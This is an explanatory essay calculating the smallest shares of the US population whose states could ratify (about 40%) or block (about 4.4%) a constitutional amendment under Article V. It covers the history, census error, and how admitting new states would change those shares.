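# The smallest share of Americans that could ratify or block a US constitutional amendment

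## What Article V requires and why population does not count

Under Article V of the United States Constitution, an amendment takes effect once three-fourths of the states, currently 38 of 50, have ratified it. Each state has one vote, so Wyoming, with about 589,000 residents, has as much say as California, with about 39.4 million. According to official population estimates for July 2025, the 38 least populous states hold about 40.4% of the 50 states' population, and they could ratify an amendment even if the other 12 refused. Thirteen states can block an amendment by not ratifying it, and the 13 least populous hold about 4.4% of that population.

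These percentages are the minimum ratifying share and the minimum blocking share. Both are lower bounds, showing only how few people can live in a set of states large enough to ratify or block an amendment. They do not predict that the smallest states will act together. Those states are an unlikely alliance, since the 13 include Vermont and Hawaii as well as Wyoming and the Dakotas. The figures do not measure support either, because some residents disagree with their state's decision and the totals include children and others who cannot vote. They also cover only ratification. An amendment must first be proposed, and a coalition of small states is in a much weaker position at that stage.

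### Proposal and ratification

Congress can propose an amendment by a two-thirds vote in each house. Two-thirds of the state legislatures, now 34, can also apply for a convention to propose amendments, which Congress "shall" then call. No such convention has ever met. GovInfo's *Article V*, the federal government's annotated edition of the clause, reports that members of Congress have introduced more than 11,000 amendments. Thirty-three won the necessary votes and went to the states, which ratified 27. The president has no part in this; according to the National Archives' *Constitutional Amendment Process*, a proposal does not go to the White House for signature.

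Congress then chooses whether state legislatures or conventions elected in each state for the purpose will decide on ratification. Either one is a consent body, meaning one whose approval the rule requires. The Supreme Court held in 1931 that this choice belongs to Congress alone, whatever the amendment is about. Congress has chosen conventions only once, in 1933, for the Twenty-First Amendment, which ended Prohibition. One likely motive, as GovInfo notes, was to avoid the temperance lobby, which was still powerful in the state legislatures but could not influence specially elected delegates. An interest group with influence over state legislatures therefore cannot be sure that Congress will let them decide.

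Robert Natelson, a retired law professor, explains in the Heritage Foundation's *Amendments—Ratification Process* (2025) that each state legislative chamber or convention decides by a majority of those present and voting, unless its own rules require more. The Supreme Court has twice held that a ratifying legislature is not bound by state constitutional constraints such as a compulsory referendum or a governor's veto. So when legislatures ratify, voters can influence the decision only through the legislators they elect.

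### Thirty-eight to ratify, thirteen to block

Three-fourths of 50 is 37.5. Half a state cannot ratify, so the ratification threshold is 38. The blocking number follows by subtraction. If 12 states refuse, 38 remain, which is just enough. If 13 refuse, 37 remain and the amendment fails. In general the blocking number is the number of states, minus the ratification threshold, plus one:

50 − 38 + 1 = 13

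Dividing the number of states by four and rounding up gives the correct blocking number for 50 states, but the result is one too low whenever the number of states is divisible by four. With 52 states, for example, 39 would be needed to ratify and 14 to block, but a quarter of 52 is 13. The philosopher Peter Suber's *Population Changes and Constitutional Amendments* (1987), which contains most of the early arithmetic on this subject, mistakenly gives the blocking number for 52 states as 15 in a footnote.

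A legislature can block an amendment by doing nothing, but a refusal is not necessarily final. Georgia and the Carolinas rejected the Fourteenth Amendment, then ratified it under the new governments of Reconstruction, and Congress counted their ratifications. Whether a state can withdraw a ratification is less settled, though Natelson argues that it can. Since 1917 Congress has usually set a deadline of seven years. Without a deadline, a proposal seems to stay open indefinitely. The Twenty-Seventh Amendment, on congressional pay, became law more than 202 years after Congress proposed it. To block an amendment, thirteen states therefore have to withhold ratification for as long as it is open.

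Suber uses a thought experiment to show how little population matters here. If three-fourths of all Americans moved to California, the other 49 states could still adopt an amendment over its dissent or block any amendment it wanted. Even if California held 99.99% of the population and its citizens were unanimous, it would have one vote.

He also claims that something like New California already exists, spread over several states. Using the 1980 census, he found that about 40% of the population could adopt an amendment and about 4% could veto one. Those shares are close to today's. The 12 most populous states now hold about 59.6% of the 50 states' residents, but together they cannot ratify an amendment and are one state short of being able to block one.

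### The case for equal votes

This rule replaced a stricter one. Under the Articles of Confederation, the charter that preceded the Constitution, an amendment needed the approval of Congress and every state legislature, and none ever passed. At the Philadelphia convention of 1787, Roger Sherman of Connecticut wanted to keep requiring the consent of all the states. James Wilson of Pennsylvania proposed two-thirds and lost by six votes to five. He then proposed three-fourths, and the delegates agreed unanimously. Suber finds no debate at the convention about whether the required number of states could contain a minority of the people, although Alexander Hamilton, who was a delegate, later made that point about majorities of states in general.

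One justification for giving states equal votes is that the Union is a compact among states, and that the parties to a compact should have equal say in changing it. James Madison gave the classic account in *Federalist 39*, one of the essays written in 1787–88 to defend the proposed Constitution. At the time, a "federal" arrangement meant a league of sovereign states, and a "national" one treated all the people as a single body. Madison called ratifying the Constitution a federal act because the people would assent to it state by state, and each state would bind only itself.

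Madison then applied the same test to the amendment rule. A wholly national rule would let a majority of the people of the Union change the Constitution whenever they liked, while a wholly federal rule would require every state to agree to every change. He concluded that Article V is "neither wholly national nor wholly federal". It is partly federal because it computes the proportion "by states, not by citizens", and partly national because an amendment can pass without the agreement of every state.

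The national element is only the power of 38 states to bind the 12 that disagree, and population has no weight in it. The compact argument doesn't by itself explain why large and small states should count the same under this rule. Parties to a compact normally each have a veto, as the states did under the Articles of Confederation, but Article V lets three-fourths of the states bind the rest.

The usual reason given for counting states rather than people is that small states need protection. If the three-fourths requirement applied to population, the 20 most populous states could, on the 2025 estimates, ratify an amendment over the objections of the other 30. Under the actual rule, the 37 most populous states, with about 95.6% of residents, cannot ratify one if the remaining 13 refuse.

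The small states of 1787 wanted more protection than this. Sherman feared that three-fourths of the states might use Article V to strip smaller ones of their seats in the Senate. The convention rejected his first proposed safeguard, eight states to three. He responded by moving to strike out Article V altogether, which also failed. Gouverneur Morris then offered the narrower clause that survives today, which prevents any state from losing its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. In his notes, quoted in another Heritage Foundation essay, Madison attributed the clause's easy passage to "the circulating murmurs of the small States". Equal votes on ratification let 13 small states block an amendment together, but Sherman was right that they do not protect a small state on its own.

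The National Constitution Center's *Scholar Exchange*, a teaching document, instead defends the high threshold as a way of limiting amendments to those with broad support among the American people. Richard Duncan's *Electoral Votes, the Senate, and Article V* similarly treats the rule as requiring consensus among the states for change. An essay at Law & Liberty, drawing on the legal scholars John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport, adds that the child labor and equal rights amendments are the only seriously popular ones to have failed because of the state requirement, and says the courts made both unnecessary.

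Those are two large exceptions out of six failures. The claim also leaves out proposals that Congress never sent to the states because their backers expected at least 13 states to refuse. Still, the argument from breadth has some merit, because a campaign that has to win in 38 legislatures will normally win some large states. But the rule does not require it to, and many states can agree on an amendment that most people oppose.

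### The democratic objection

Malapportionment means giving voting units equal weight although their populations differ. The Senate is the familiar American example. Eric Orts (2019), in *Senate Democracy*, calls it radically unrepresentative because citizens of California or Texas have much less voting weight there than citizens of lightly populated states. Ratification has the same defect, which Suber also measures by comparing citizens' voting weight. He counts the voice of a citizen of the most populous state as one unit, then divides that state's population by another state's to get the voice of a citizen there. In 1980 an Alaskan had about 59 times the voice of a Californian. The same calculation for 2025 gives a Wyoming resident about 67 times the voice of a Californian.

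In *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), the Supreme Court required states to apportion both houses of their legislatures substantially by population. Courts have never extended this principle to Article V, because the article sets its own procedure. Wyoming and California therefore have equal votes on ratifying an amendment, even though the districts within each state's legislature must be close to equal in population.

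Suber does not think the framers were wrong to count by state. In their day any three-fourths of the states contained a clear majority of the people, so the choice did little harm to democracy. New states and internal migration later changed the rule's effect, though nobody voted for that change. He also argues that the original reason for the rule no longer applies, because the small states that needed an inducement to join have long since joined. A defender can reply that a bargain still binds after one side has received its benefit. That reply has some force, but the framers entrenched only the Senate part of the bargain and left the ratification rule open to amendment, like most of the Constitution.

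The rule also does not reliably protect vulnerable minorities, though protecting them is the most sympathetic reason for letting a few people block the many. Using data from around 1980, Suber found that Black and Hispanic Americans, union members and people below the poverty line lived disproportionately in the large states, where each person has less say under the rule. That pattern may have shifted in the more than 40 years since. Even if it has, the rule gives extra weight to people for living in small states, whether or not they need protection.

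Some critics object to Article V on grounds that would apply even if all 50 states had the same population. *Amendment*, a comment in the *California Law Review* on the historian Jill Lepore's work, argues that the amending power belongs mainly to Congress and the state legislatures, which may become oppressive or ineffective. Suber distinguishes this kind of problem from the one caused by unequal state populations. When legislators ignore their own constituents and pass an amendment that most people oppose, he calls it minority amendment of the "republican" type, because the risk comes with any government by representatives. He calls it the "federalist" type when small states outvote large ones, which could happen even if every legislature represented its citizens perfectly.

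He regards the federalist type as the deeper flaw because the normal checks do not prevent it. Legislators who defy their constituents risk losing their seats, but legislators from a small state who vote as their constituents wish do not face that risk, even if most of the country is against them.

### Winning units instead of people

If consent is counted by unit, could a group with much better AI than its rivals win the few units that cost least?

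In *Federalist No. 10*, Madison defined a faction as a number of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, united by a common passion or interest against the rights of others. An AI-advantaged faction is a company, party, government or other group whose AI systems are much better or more numerous than its opponents'. Such a group need not oppose the rights of others, so it counts even if it sincerely believes its amendment would benefit everybody. The definition does not single out any particular company, party or country.

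A faction trying to ratify or block an amendment would not need to persuade most Americans. In a national referendum, it would have to win over tens of millions of voters. Under Article V, it could use a cheapest-unit strategy, spending only on the states that cost least to win and stopping when it had enough. To block an amendment, it would need 13 states, and in each of them a majority in one legislative chamber is normally enough to withhold ratification. To ratify one, it would need 38, so it would have to campaign in most of the country.

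How worrying this is depends on whether small states cost less to win, which cannot be judged from population alone. A small legislature with a firm majority on the other side may cost more to win than a large one that is undecided. It also depends on whether better AI makes winning a state cheaper, and on whether opponents notice in time to spend in the same places. But if the faction did persuade the residents of enough small states, voters there would not punish their legislators for going along, and residents of the large states could not vote those legislators out.

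## How to calculate the smallest shares able to ratify or block

The smallest share of Americans able to block an amendment is the combined population of the 13 least populous states divided by the population of all 50. The smallest share able to ratify one is calculated the same way, using the 38 least populous states.

In symbols, let p₁ be the population of the smallest state, p₂ that of the next smallest, and so on up to p₅₀. The smallest share of the population that k states can hold is

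(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) ÷ (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₅₀)

where k is 13 for blocking and 38 for ratifying. For ratifying, it is quicker to add up the 12 most populous states and subtract their share from 100%.

### Why sorting finds the true minimum

No group of 13 states can hold fewer people than the 13 smallest, so we don't need to check all of the roughly 355 billion ways to choose 13 states from 50.

Any other set of 13 states includes at least one state that is not among the 13 smallest and leaves out at least one that is. Swapping the larger state for the smaller one lowers the set's population, or leaves it unchanged if the two states are exactly tied. After at most 13 such swaps, only the 13 smallest states remain. Since no swap raises the total, the original set had at least as many people as the 13 smallest states. The same argument works for 38 states, and adding more states than the rule requires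 only adds people.

So a mistake in sorting the states can make the result too high but never too low. Suber's *The Possibility of Federalist Minority Amendment* (1987), an appendix that calculates both shares for every census from 1790 to 1980, ranks Wisconsin (2,632,000 people) above Georgia (2,896,000) in its 1920 list. It therefore counts Georgia among the smallest three-fourths of the states and leaves Wisconsin out, which gives a minimum ratifying share of 43.88%. With the two states in the right order, the share is 43.63%.

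The argument also depends on every state having one vote, as it does under Article V. It fails when states have different numbers of votes, as in the Electoral College. Suppose a proposal needs four votes. State A has three votes and 3 million people, while B and C have two votes and 2.2 million people each. A has the fewest people per vote, but it needs another state to reach four votes, which brings the total to 5.2 million people. B and C together have four votes and only 4.4 million people. Mathematicians call this a knapsack problem, and sorting states by people per vote does not reliably solve it.

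### The results for 2025 and 2020

The populations below are for 1 July 2025 and come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Estimates of the Total Resident Population and Resident Population Age 18 Years and Older* (2026). The table leaves out the states ranked 15 to 36 and 40 to 49, but the running totals include them.

| Rank from smallest | State | Residents | Running total | Share of the 50 states |
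|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wyoming | 588,753 | 588,753 | 0.17% |
| 2 | Vermont | 644,663 | 1,233,416 | 0.36% |
| 3 | Alaska | 737,270 | 1,970,686 | 0.58% |
| 4 | North Dakota | 799,358 | 2,770,044 | 0.81% |
| 5 | South Dakota | 935,094 | 3,705,138 | 1.09% |
| 6 | Delaware | 1,059,952 | 4,765,090 | 1.40% |
| 7 | Rhode Island | 1,114,521 | 5,879,611 | 1.72% |
| 8 | Montana | 1,144,694 | 7,024,305 | 2.06% |
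| 9 | Maine | 1,414,874 | 8,439,179 | 2.47% |
| 10 | New Hampshire | 1,415,342 | 9,854,521 | 2.89% |
| 11 | Hawaii | 1,432,820 | 11,287,341 | 3.31% |
| 12 | West Virginia | 1,766,147 | 13,053,488 | 3.83% |
| **13** | **Nebraska** | **2,018,006** | **15,071,494** | **4.42%** |
| 14 | Idaho | 2,029,733 | 17,101,227 | 5.01% |
| 37 | Arizona | 7,623,818 | 129,824,112 | 38.06% |
| **38** | **Washington** | **8,001,020** | **137,825,132** | **40.41%** |
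| 39 | Virginia | 8,880,107 | 146,705,239 | 43.01% |
| 50 | California | 39,355,309 | 341,091,212 | 100% |

The 13 smallest states, enough to block an amendment, have about 15.07 million people. The 38 smallest, enough to ratify one, have about 137.8 million. The other 12 states (Virginia, New Jersey, Michigan, North Carolina, Georgia, Ohio, Illinois, Pennsylvania, New York, Florida, Texas and California) have about 203.3 million in total.

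Comparing the sum of the 50 state figures with the national total minus the District of Columbia will usually expose a mistyped row. The shares of the 38 smallest states and the 12 largest must also add up to 100%. Suber's 1980 figures add up to only 99.67%, with the 12 most populous states at 58.55% and the other 38 at 41.12%. His own state populations give 58.88% for the 12, so his minimum ratifying share of 41.12% was right and the 58.55% was a slip.

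He also worried needlessly that his blocking shares might overstate the minimum when the number of states is not divisible by four. He calculated them by taking the population left over after the most populous three-fourths of the states and adding that of the next state up. Because he had already rounded the three-fourths up to a whole state, the states left over are always one short of being able to block, so the extra state is always needed.

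The 2020 census gives nearly the same results. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Resident Population for the 50 States, the District of Columbia, and Puerto Rico*, the 13 smallest states had 14.62 million people, or 4.42% of the 50 states' population, and the 38 smallest had 133.6 million, or 40.4%. The 38 smallest states were the same as in 2025, but the thirteenth smallest was Idaho rather than Nebraska. Idaho grew faster and, according to current estimates, passed Nebraska between July 2024 and July 2025.

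### How much one state matters

Idaho and Nebraska now have such similar populations that mistakenly using Idaho instead of Nebraska for 2025 would add only 11,727 people to the group, or about 0.003 percentage points to its share. Their order could also change again when the estimates are revised. As the U.S. Census Bureau's *State Population Totals and Components of Change* explains, each new release of the annual estimates revises every year back to the last census. A share should therefore be published with both the year it describes and the release it is based on.

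Larger exchanges near the cutoffs also change the shares only slightly. If Wyoming refused to join a blocking group and Idaho took its place, the group's share would rise from 4.42% to 4.84%. If Virginia replaced Washington in the ratifying group, its share would rise from 40.4% to 40.7%.

Only the very large states change a group's share of the population much. The smallest 13-state blocking group that includes California holds 15.4% of the population, more than three times the minimum. If California replaced Washington among the 38 ratifying states, the group would hold 49.6%, so a coalition that includes the most populous state could still ratify an amendment while representing slightly less than half of the people.

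### Which population to divide by

The population of the 50 states is the natural denominator because the states vote on ratification. Suber also excluded the District of Columbia because it has never been eligible to ratify amendments. But the Constitution also matters to people who live outside the states, which is a reason to include them when calculating what share of all Americans could change it.

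The national total that most people look up falls between these two. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Resident population and net change* defines it as including the District but excluding Puerto Rico, the smaller island territories, armed forces overseas, and other citizens living abroad. Dividing by that total gives 4.41% to block and 40.3% to ratify. Adding Puerto Rico's 3.2 million residents to the total lowers the ratifying share to just below 40%.

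| Population counted | Minimum blocking share | Minimum ratifying share |
|---|---|---|
| Residents of the 50 states, July 2025 | 4.42% | 40.41% |
| The same, plus the District of Columbia | 4.41% | 40.33% |
| The same, plus the District and Puerto Rico | 4.37% | 39.95% |
| Adults in the 50 states, July 2025 | 4.47% | 40.32% |
| Residents of the 50 states, 2020 census | 4.42% | 40.38% |
| The same, corrected for estimated census error | 4.36% | 40.33% |

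The four smaller territories together had about 338,000 people in 2020, and including them would bring the ratifying share to about 39.9%. All these variants lower both shares, because the people they add count toward the total population but don't live in a state that could join the coalition.

Another official total is the apportionment population, which Congress uses to divide House seats among the states. The U.S. Census Bureau (2021) defines it as the resident population of the 50 states plus military and civilian federal personnel overseas, and the dependents living with them, if the Bureau can assign them to a home state. The overseas group added about 349,000 people in 2020. Even if all of them had been assigned to the 13 smallest states, the blocking share would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points.

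Counting only adults instead of all residents removes children, who cannot vote, from both the state and national totals. Adults make up a slightly larger share of the population in small states, so the blocking share rises to 4.47%. The ratifying share falls slightly, to 40.3%. The 13 smallest and 38 smallest states are the same by either count.

Counting only adult citizens would better approximate the possible electorate. Noncitizens live disproportionately in large states such as California, Texas and Florida, so excluding them should raise both shares. If, hypothetically, one adult in ten in the 12 largest states were a noncitizen, and one in twenty in the other 38, the blocking share would be about 4.6% and the ratifying share about 41.6%. Excluding noncitizens changes the shares more than the choice about the District does, but neither share changes much.

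### Errors in the census

Census counts are not exact, and some of the largest errors in 2020 were in small states. The Census Bureau measures these errors with a separate post-enumeration survey. For 2020, it interviewed about 114,000 households in a sample of blocks, matched the people it found to their census records, and estimated how many people the census had missed or wrongly included. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *2020 Census Undercounts in Six States, Overcounts in Eight* (2022), the census overcounted Hawaii by 6.79%, Delaware by 5.45% and Rhode Island by 5.05%. All three are among the 13 smallest states. The census also undercounted Florida by 3.48% and Texas by 1.92%, both of which are outside the ratifying group.

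These rates need some care. The formula, which the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) sets out, is

net coverage rate = 100 × (census count − survey estimate) ÷ survey estimate

Dividing a count by 1 plus the rate, written as a decimal, therefore corrects it. The census counted about 1,415,000 people in Hawaii's households. Dividing that count by 1.0679 gives about 1,325,000, or 90,000 fewer people.

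*2020 Census State Level Accuracy* (O'Hare, 2022) lists each state's household population and its overcount or undercount rate, but it has two errors. O'Hare multiplies the census count by the rate to get an overcount of 96,000 for Hawaii, which is slightly too high because the rate is a percentage of the survey estimate. He also lists Mississippi as overcounted by 4.11%, when the Census Bureau found an undercount of that size.

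Making those two corrections and adjusting every state's count lowers the 2020 blocking share from 4.42% to 4.36% and the ratifying share from 40.38% to 40.33%. The effect is small partly because the errors offset one another. Among the 13 smallest states, the adjustment removes about 190,000 people from Hawaii, Delaware and Rhode Island combined but adds about 92,000 to Montana, Idaho and Wyoming. Among the 12 largest, it adds about 1.3 million to Florida and Texas combined but removes about 650,000 from New York.

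The corrections are uncertain, especially for small states, where the Bureau interviewed fewer households. The survey put Montana's undercount at 4.39%, higher than Florida's, but only Florida's was statistically distinguishable from zero. For Delaware, the 90% confidence interval in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the Count* (2022) runs from an overcount of 0.81% to one of 10.09%. The National Academies report that standard errors were generally 60–80% larger than in 2010, because the sample was smaller and fewer households responded.

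Even so, errors of this size can change such a small share only slightly. The corrected blocking share would be 4.33% if the true overcounts in Hawaii, Delaware and Rhode Island were all at the top of their intervals, and 4.39% if they were all at the bottom. Even if the census had overcounted each of the 13 smallest states by 5% and counted everyone else correctly, the share would be about 4.2%.

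The survey covers only people in households and leaves out remote Alaska, so it cannot detect errors in the count of people in college dormitories, nursing homes and prisons. The adjusted figures above keep the census count for all of these groups. The Bureau makes its 2025 estimates by starting from a 2020 base, adding births and net migration, and subtracting deaths, so they still contain counting errors, including most of Hawaii's overcount. Carrying the 2020 corrections forward would give 2025 shares of about 4.35% to block and 40.4% to ratify.

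None of this affects whether an amendment passes. Census error can change a state's representation in the House, because seats depend on population. The National Academies cite a simulation by the American Redistricting Project in which corrected counts for 14 states would have cost Minnesota and Rhode Island a seat each and denied Colorado the one it gained, but each state would still have had one vote on ratification.

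### Common mistakes

The easiest mistake is to stop at 12 states when calculating the blocking share. Leaving out the thirteenth, Nebraska, lowers the share from 4.42% to 3.83%, or by about 2 million people. Rounding 37.5 states down to 37 also understates the ratifying share, giving 38.1%. Both errors are several times larger than the effect of including the District or correcting the census.

Another mistake is to treat residents as voters. About 3 million of the 15.07 million people in the 13 smallest states are children, and it takes fewer votes than there are adults to elect the legislators who decide on an amendment. States with 4.4% of the population can block an amendment, but saying that "4.4% of Americans" can block one wrongly suggests that all those people have to agree, or that any 4.4% would be enough.

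The minimum describes only the most extreme of those 355 billion possible groups, though people also read it as a forecast. Thirteen states picked at random hold 26% of the population on average, since each state has a 13 in 50 chance of being among them. For 38 states the average is 76%. Neighboring and politically similar states tend to vote together, so real coalitions are not random, but thirteen states that refuse an amendment may still hold as little as 4.4% of the population or as much as 61.9%.

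## How the shares have changed since 1790 and how new states would change them

Patrick Henry opposed the Constitution in his speech to the Virginia Ratifying Convention on 5 June 1788, partly because he thought nobody would be able to amend it later. With 13 states, any four could block an amendment, and he estimated that the four smallest held less than a tenth of the population. A bare majority in each of those four could make its state reject an amendment, so one-twentieth of Americans could keep an oppressive government in place. He expected that government's supporters to find it easy to arrange opposition from so few people.

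His estimate was right. Delaware, Rhode Island, Georgia and New Hampshire had about 9% of the population in the 1790 census, based on the boundaries of the time, when Maine belonged to Massachusetts, and Kentucky and what is now West Virginia belonged to Virginia.

Six months before Henry spoke, Alexander Hamilton made a similar calculation in *The Federalist 22* about the Articles of Confederation, which gave each state one vote in Congress. He named seven states that formed a majority of the 13 but held less than a third of the people. Adding New York and Connecticut made nine, enough for the most important decisions, and he calculated that these nine still held less than half. The 1790 census gives about 29% for the seven and 44% for the nine. Article V required ten states to ratify an amendment, and the ten smallest had about 55%. So when the framers wrote the rule, any group of states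 large enough to ratify an amendment held a majority of the people, though possibly a narrow one.

Hamilton also thought that requiring more than a majority made obstruction easier. He imagined an ally that wanted to keep the United States in a war. If peace required two-thirds of the votes rather than a simple majority, the ally could prevent it by bribing fewer people. He was writing about votes in Congress, but the reasoning also applies to blocking an amendment through the states where that takes the fewest people.

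By the twentieth century, states with a minority of the population could ratify an amendment as well as block one. Suber credits Joseph R. Long with pointing out in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1915 that the 12 most populous of the 48 states held more than half the population. The other 36 states, which were enough to ratify, held about 44.5% in the 1910 census.

Charles Black (1963), in *The Proposed Amendment of Article V*, estimated that the 38 smallest states held about 40% of Americans. He was attacking a plan that would have let state legislatures propose and ratify amendments without Congress or a convention. Using data for 34 of those 38 states, he found that districts with only 38% of a state's people could, on average, elect a majority of its more representative chamber. He multiplied the two percentages to estimate that legislators representing about 15% of Americans could ratify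 an amendment. A year later, *Reynolds v. Sims* removed most of the distortion within states. Black accepted that small states could veto amendments but objected to letting them impose amendments on everyone else.

### Two centuries of census figures

The table's figures up to 1980 are Suber's, with corrections for 1900 and 1920. The later figures come from applying the same method to subsequent census counts and the 2025 estimates.

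| Year | States | States a ratifying group can leave out | Minimum ratifying share | Minimum blocking share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 12 | 3 | 56.7% | 13.3% |
| 1820 | 22 | 5 | 49.6% | 6.2% |
| 1840 | 26 | 6 | 50.2% | 8.3% |
| 1860 | 33 | 8 | 48.4% | 6.9% |
| 1880 | 38 | 9 | 49.6% | 5.8% |
| 1900 | 45 | 11 | 45.2% | 4.5% |
| 1920 | 48 | 12 | 43.6% | 5.0% |
| 1940 | 48 | 12 | 42.0% | 4.7% |
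| 1960 | 50 | 12 | 40.4% | 4.1% |
| 1970 | 50 | 12 | 39.9% | 4.1% |
| 1980 | 50 | 12 | 41.1% | 4.3% |
| 1990 | 50 | 12 | 40.3% | 4.4% |
| 2000 | 50 | 12 | 40.4% | 4.5% |
| 2010 | 50 | 12 | 40.4% | 4.5% |
| 2020 | 50 | 12 | 40.4% | 4.4% |
| 2025 | 50 | 12 | 40.4% | 4.4% |

The 1790 blocking share is higher than Henry's tenth mainly because Suber includes only states that were in the Union at the start of each census year. He therefore leaves out Rhode Island, which ratified the Constitution in May 1790.

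In *Second Thoughts on Population Changes and Constitutional Amendments*, notes he added in 1999, Suber says he copied the census figures by pencil and did the sums on a hand calculator. He expected errors and asked someone to check his work. The largest error is in 1900, where he gives the states' total population as 72.6 million, although his state figures add up to 74.6 million. The correct ratifying share for that year is 45.2%, not 43.7%.

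A smaller problem is that Suber's Virginia figures for every census before the Civil War leave out the counties that became West Virginia in 1863, though they were still part of Virginia. He concluded that a minority could ratify in 1820 and 1830 but not in 1840, and could again by 1850. Including the missing counties lowers the 1840 ratifying share from 50.2% to about 49.5%, so a minority could have ratified in 1840 too.

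### Did the ratifying share shrink steadily?

In Suber's table, the ratifying share rose in six of the 19 intervals between censuses, those ending in 1810, 1840, 1880, 1910, 1940 and 1980. This contradicts his claim that, over most of American history, each census has shown a smaller minority able to amend the Constitution than the one before.

All six rises came when the number of states that a ratifying group could leave out had stayed the same since the previous census. That number increased in nine other intervals, and the share fell every time. A ratifying group can leave out a quarter of the states, rounded down, and its share of the population is smallest when it leaves out the most populous ones. When the Union grew enough for the group to leave out another large state, the share usually dropped by several points. The long decline therefore owed a good deal to the admission of new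 states, as well as to people moving into the large ones.

Suber also compares the populations of the largest and smallest states, a ratio that rose from nearly 12 in 1790 to nearly 60 in 1980. It was much higher in between. In 1900, New York had about 173 times as many people as Nevada. By this measure, the states were far more unequal in 1900 than they are now, even though the smallest group able to ratify an amendment held a larger share of the population then. The ratio depends on only two states, so it is a poor guide to the smallest share of Americans that could ratify an amendment through 38 states or block one through 13.

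Congress has admitted no state since Hawaii in 1959, and the ratifying share has stayed between 39.9% and 41.1% in every census after that. The blocking share has risen slightly from its low in 1970. Texas and Florida have grown quickly, but New York, Pennsylvania, Illinois, Ohio and Michigan have grown more slowly than the country, so the combined share of the 12 largest states has stayed close to 60%.

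### Projections

Orts expected malapportionment to get worse because large states such as California, Florida and Texas were growing faster than small ones. But California's population fell by about 9,500 between July 2024 and July 2025, according to the American Redistricting Project. The project forecasts each state's House seats after the 2030 census by applying a weighted average of three years' growth to the 2025 estimates. It expects Texas to have 42 seats, up from 38, and California 48, down from 52. Moves between California and Texas don't change the minimum ratifying share, because both states are outside the ratifying group.

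The same source's growth figures give rough limits on how the shares could change in the coming decades. Five of the 12 largest states (Texas, Florida, North Carolina, Georgia and Virginia) gained about 893,000 people in total in the year to July 2025. Apart from California, the other large states each gained fewer than 60,000, and none shrank. The 12 largest states therefore accounted for between 50% and 70% of national growth, compared with 59.6% of the population.

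If every year until 2030 repeated those changes, the ratifying share would be between 40.1% and 40.7%. If every year until 2050 did, it would be between about 39% and 42%. The second range is only an illustration, because migration patterns will change over 25 years, but moving the share far from 40% would take a much larger shift than any since 1960.

### How a new state changes both thresholds

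Admitting a state can change the shares much faster. The number of states needed to ratify and the number needed to block always add up to one more than the total number of states, so each admission raises one of them by one. The number needed to block rises if the new total is divisible by four; otherwise, the number needed to ratify rises. With 51 states, ratifying would take 39 and blocking would take 13. With 52, ratifying would still take 39, but blocking would take 14.

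Admitting a state can sharply reduce the smallest share of Americans that could ratify an amendment if the number of states needed stays the same. After Maine joined in March 1820, the Union had 23 states and needed 18 to ratify. The 18 smallest held about 50.5% of the people. Missouri became the twenty-fourth state in August 1821, and the threshold stayed at 18. Missouri, with about 67,000 people, could now replace Kentucky, with about 564,000, in the smallest ratifying group. That group's share fell to about 45%, although Missouri had less than 1% of the population.

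The District of Columbia and Puerto Rico are the most likely candidates for statehood today. The District has about 694,000 residents, which would place it between Vermont and Alaska. It would take Nebraska's place among the 13 smallest states and lower the blocking share to 4.0%. The ratification threshold would rise to 39 states, so the ratifying group would be the present 38 states plus the District, with 40.5% of the population.

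If Puerto Rico became the fifty-second state, it would replace Washington State in the ratifying group. Puerto Rico has 3.2 million people and Washington has 8.0 million, so the ratifying share would fall to 38.8%, lower than in any census so far. A blocking group would need Nebraska again, so its share would rise to 4.6%.

| States admitted | Total states | Needed to ratify | Needed to block | Minimum ratifying share | Minimum blocking share |
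|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 38 | 13 | 40.4% | 4.4% |
| District of Columbia | 51 | 39 | 13 | 40.5% | 4.0% |
| Puerto Rico | 51 | 39 | 13 | 41.0% | 4.4% |
| Both | 52 | 39 | 14 | 38.8% | 4.6% |
| 127 District neighborhoods | 177 | 133 | 45 | 1.6% | under 0.1% |

### Creating states to win the vote

The last row of the table comes from a proposal in "Pack the Union", an anonymous note published in the *Harvard Law Review* in January 2020. Dakota Free Press' *Harvard Law Note Proposes 127 New States to Fix Unequal Representation* (2020) quotes its plan. Congress would shrink the District to a few core federal buildings and admit each of its 127 neighborhoods as a state. The enlarged Union would then amend the Constitution to replace the Electoral College with a popular vote, move the Senate's power to a body that represents citizens equally, and enlarge the House so that all its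 districts had equal populations. A fourth amendment would require later amendments to be ratified by states representing most Americans.

With 177 states, 133 would have to ratify, so the 127 neighborhoods would need only six of the present states to join them. If those were the six least populous, the 133 states would have about 5.5 million people, or 1.6% of the population. The new states would also elect 254 of the 354 senators, more than the two-thirds needed to propose an amendment, but they would not have two-thirds of the House. Congress would have to create 150 new states for them to ratify an amendment without any of the existing ones.

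Blocking an amendment would take far fewer new states. Seventeen would bring the total to 67, of which 51 would have to ratify, so the new states could block any amendment even if all 50 existing states supported it. They might have only a few thousand residents each. Sixteen new states would not be enough, because blocking an amendment among 66 states also takes 17. Adding 17 states would also make it easier for a minority to ratify, since the new states and the 34 smallest existing ones could do so with about 32% of the population.

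The Constitution sets no minimum population for a state. Route Fifty's *The 53-State Solution* (2020) explains that Congress can admit a new state by a simple majority, subject to the president's veto. If the new state would take territory from an existing one, the existing state's legislature must also agree. Senate rules have usually required 60 votes to end debate on such a bill, but the Senate can change its rules.

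The District is a harder case legally because the Constitution provides for a federal seat of government. The ACLU's *Constitutionality of Washington, D.C. Admission Act* (2019) defends admitting most of the District as a single state but identifies at least four serious arguments against it. The Twenty-Third Amendment, which gives the District its own presidential electors, is one source of these arguments. *Joe Manchin is Wrong* (Ablavsky 2021) argues that Congress has clear authority to admit the District, as it has admitted 37 other states since 1791. The political obstacle has been harder to overcome. The House passed a statehood bill in April 2021, but it stalled in the Senate (Bulman-Pozen and Johnson 2022, *Federalism and Equal Citizenship*).

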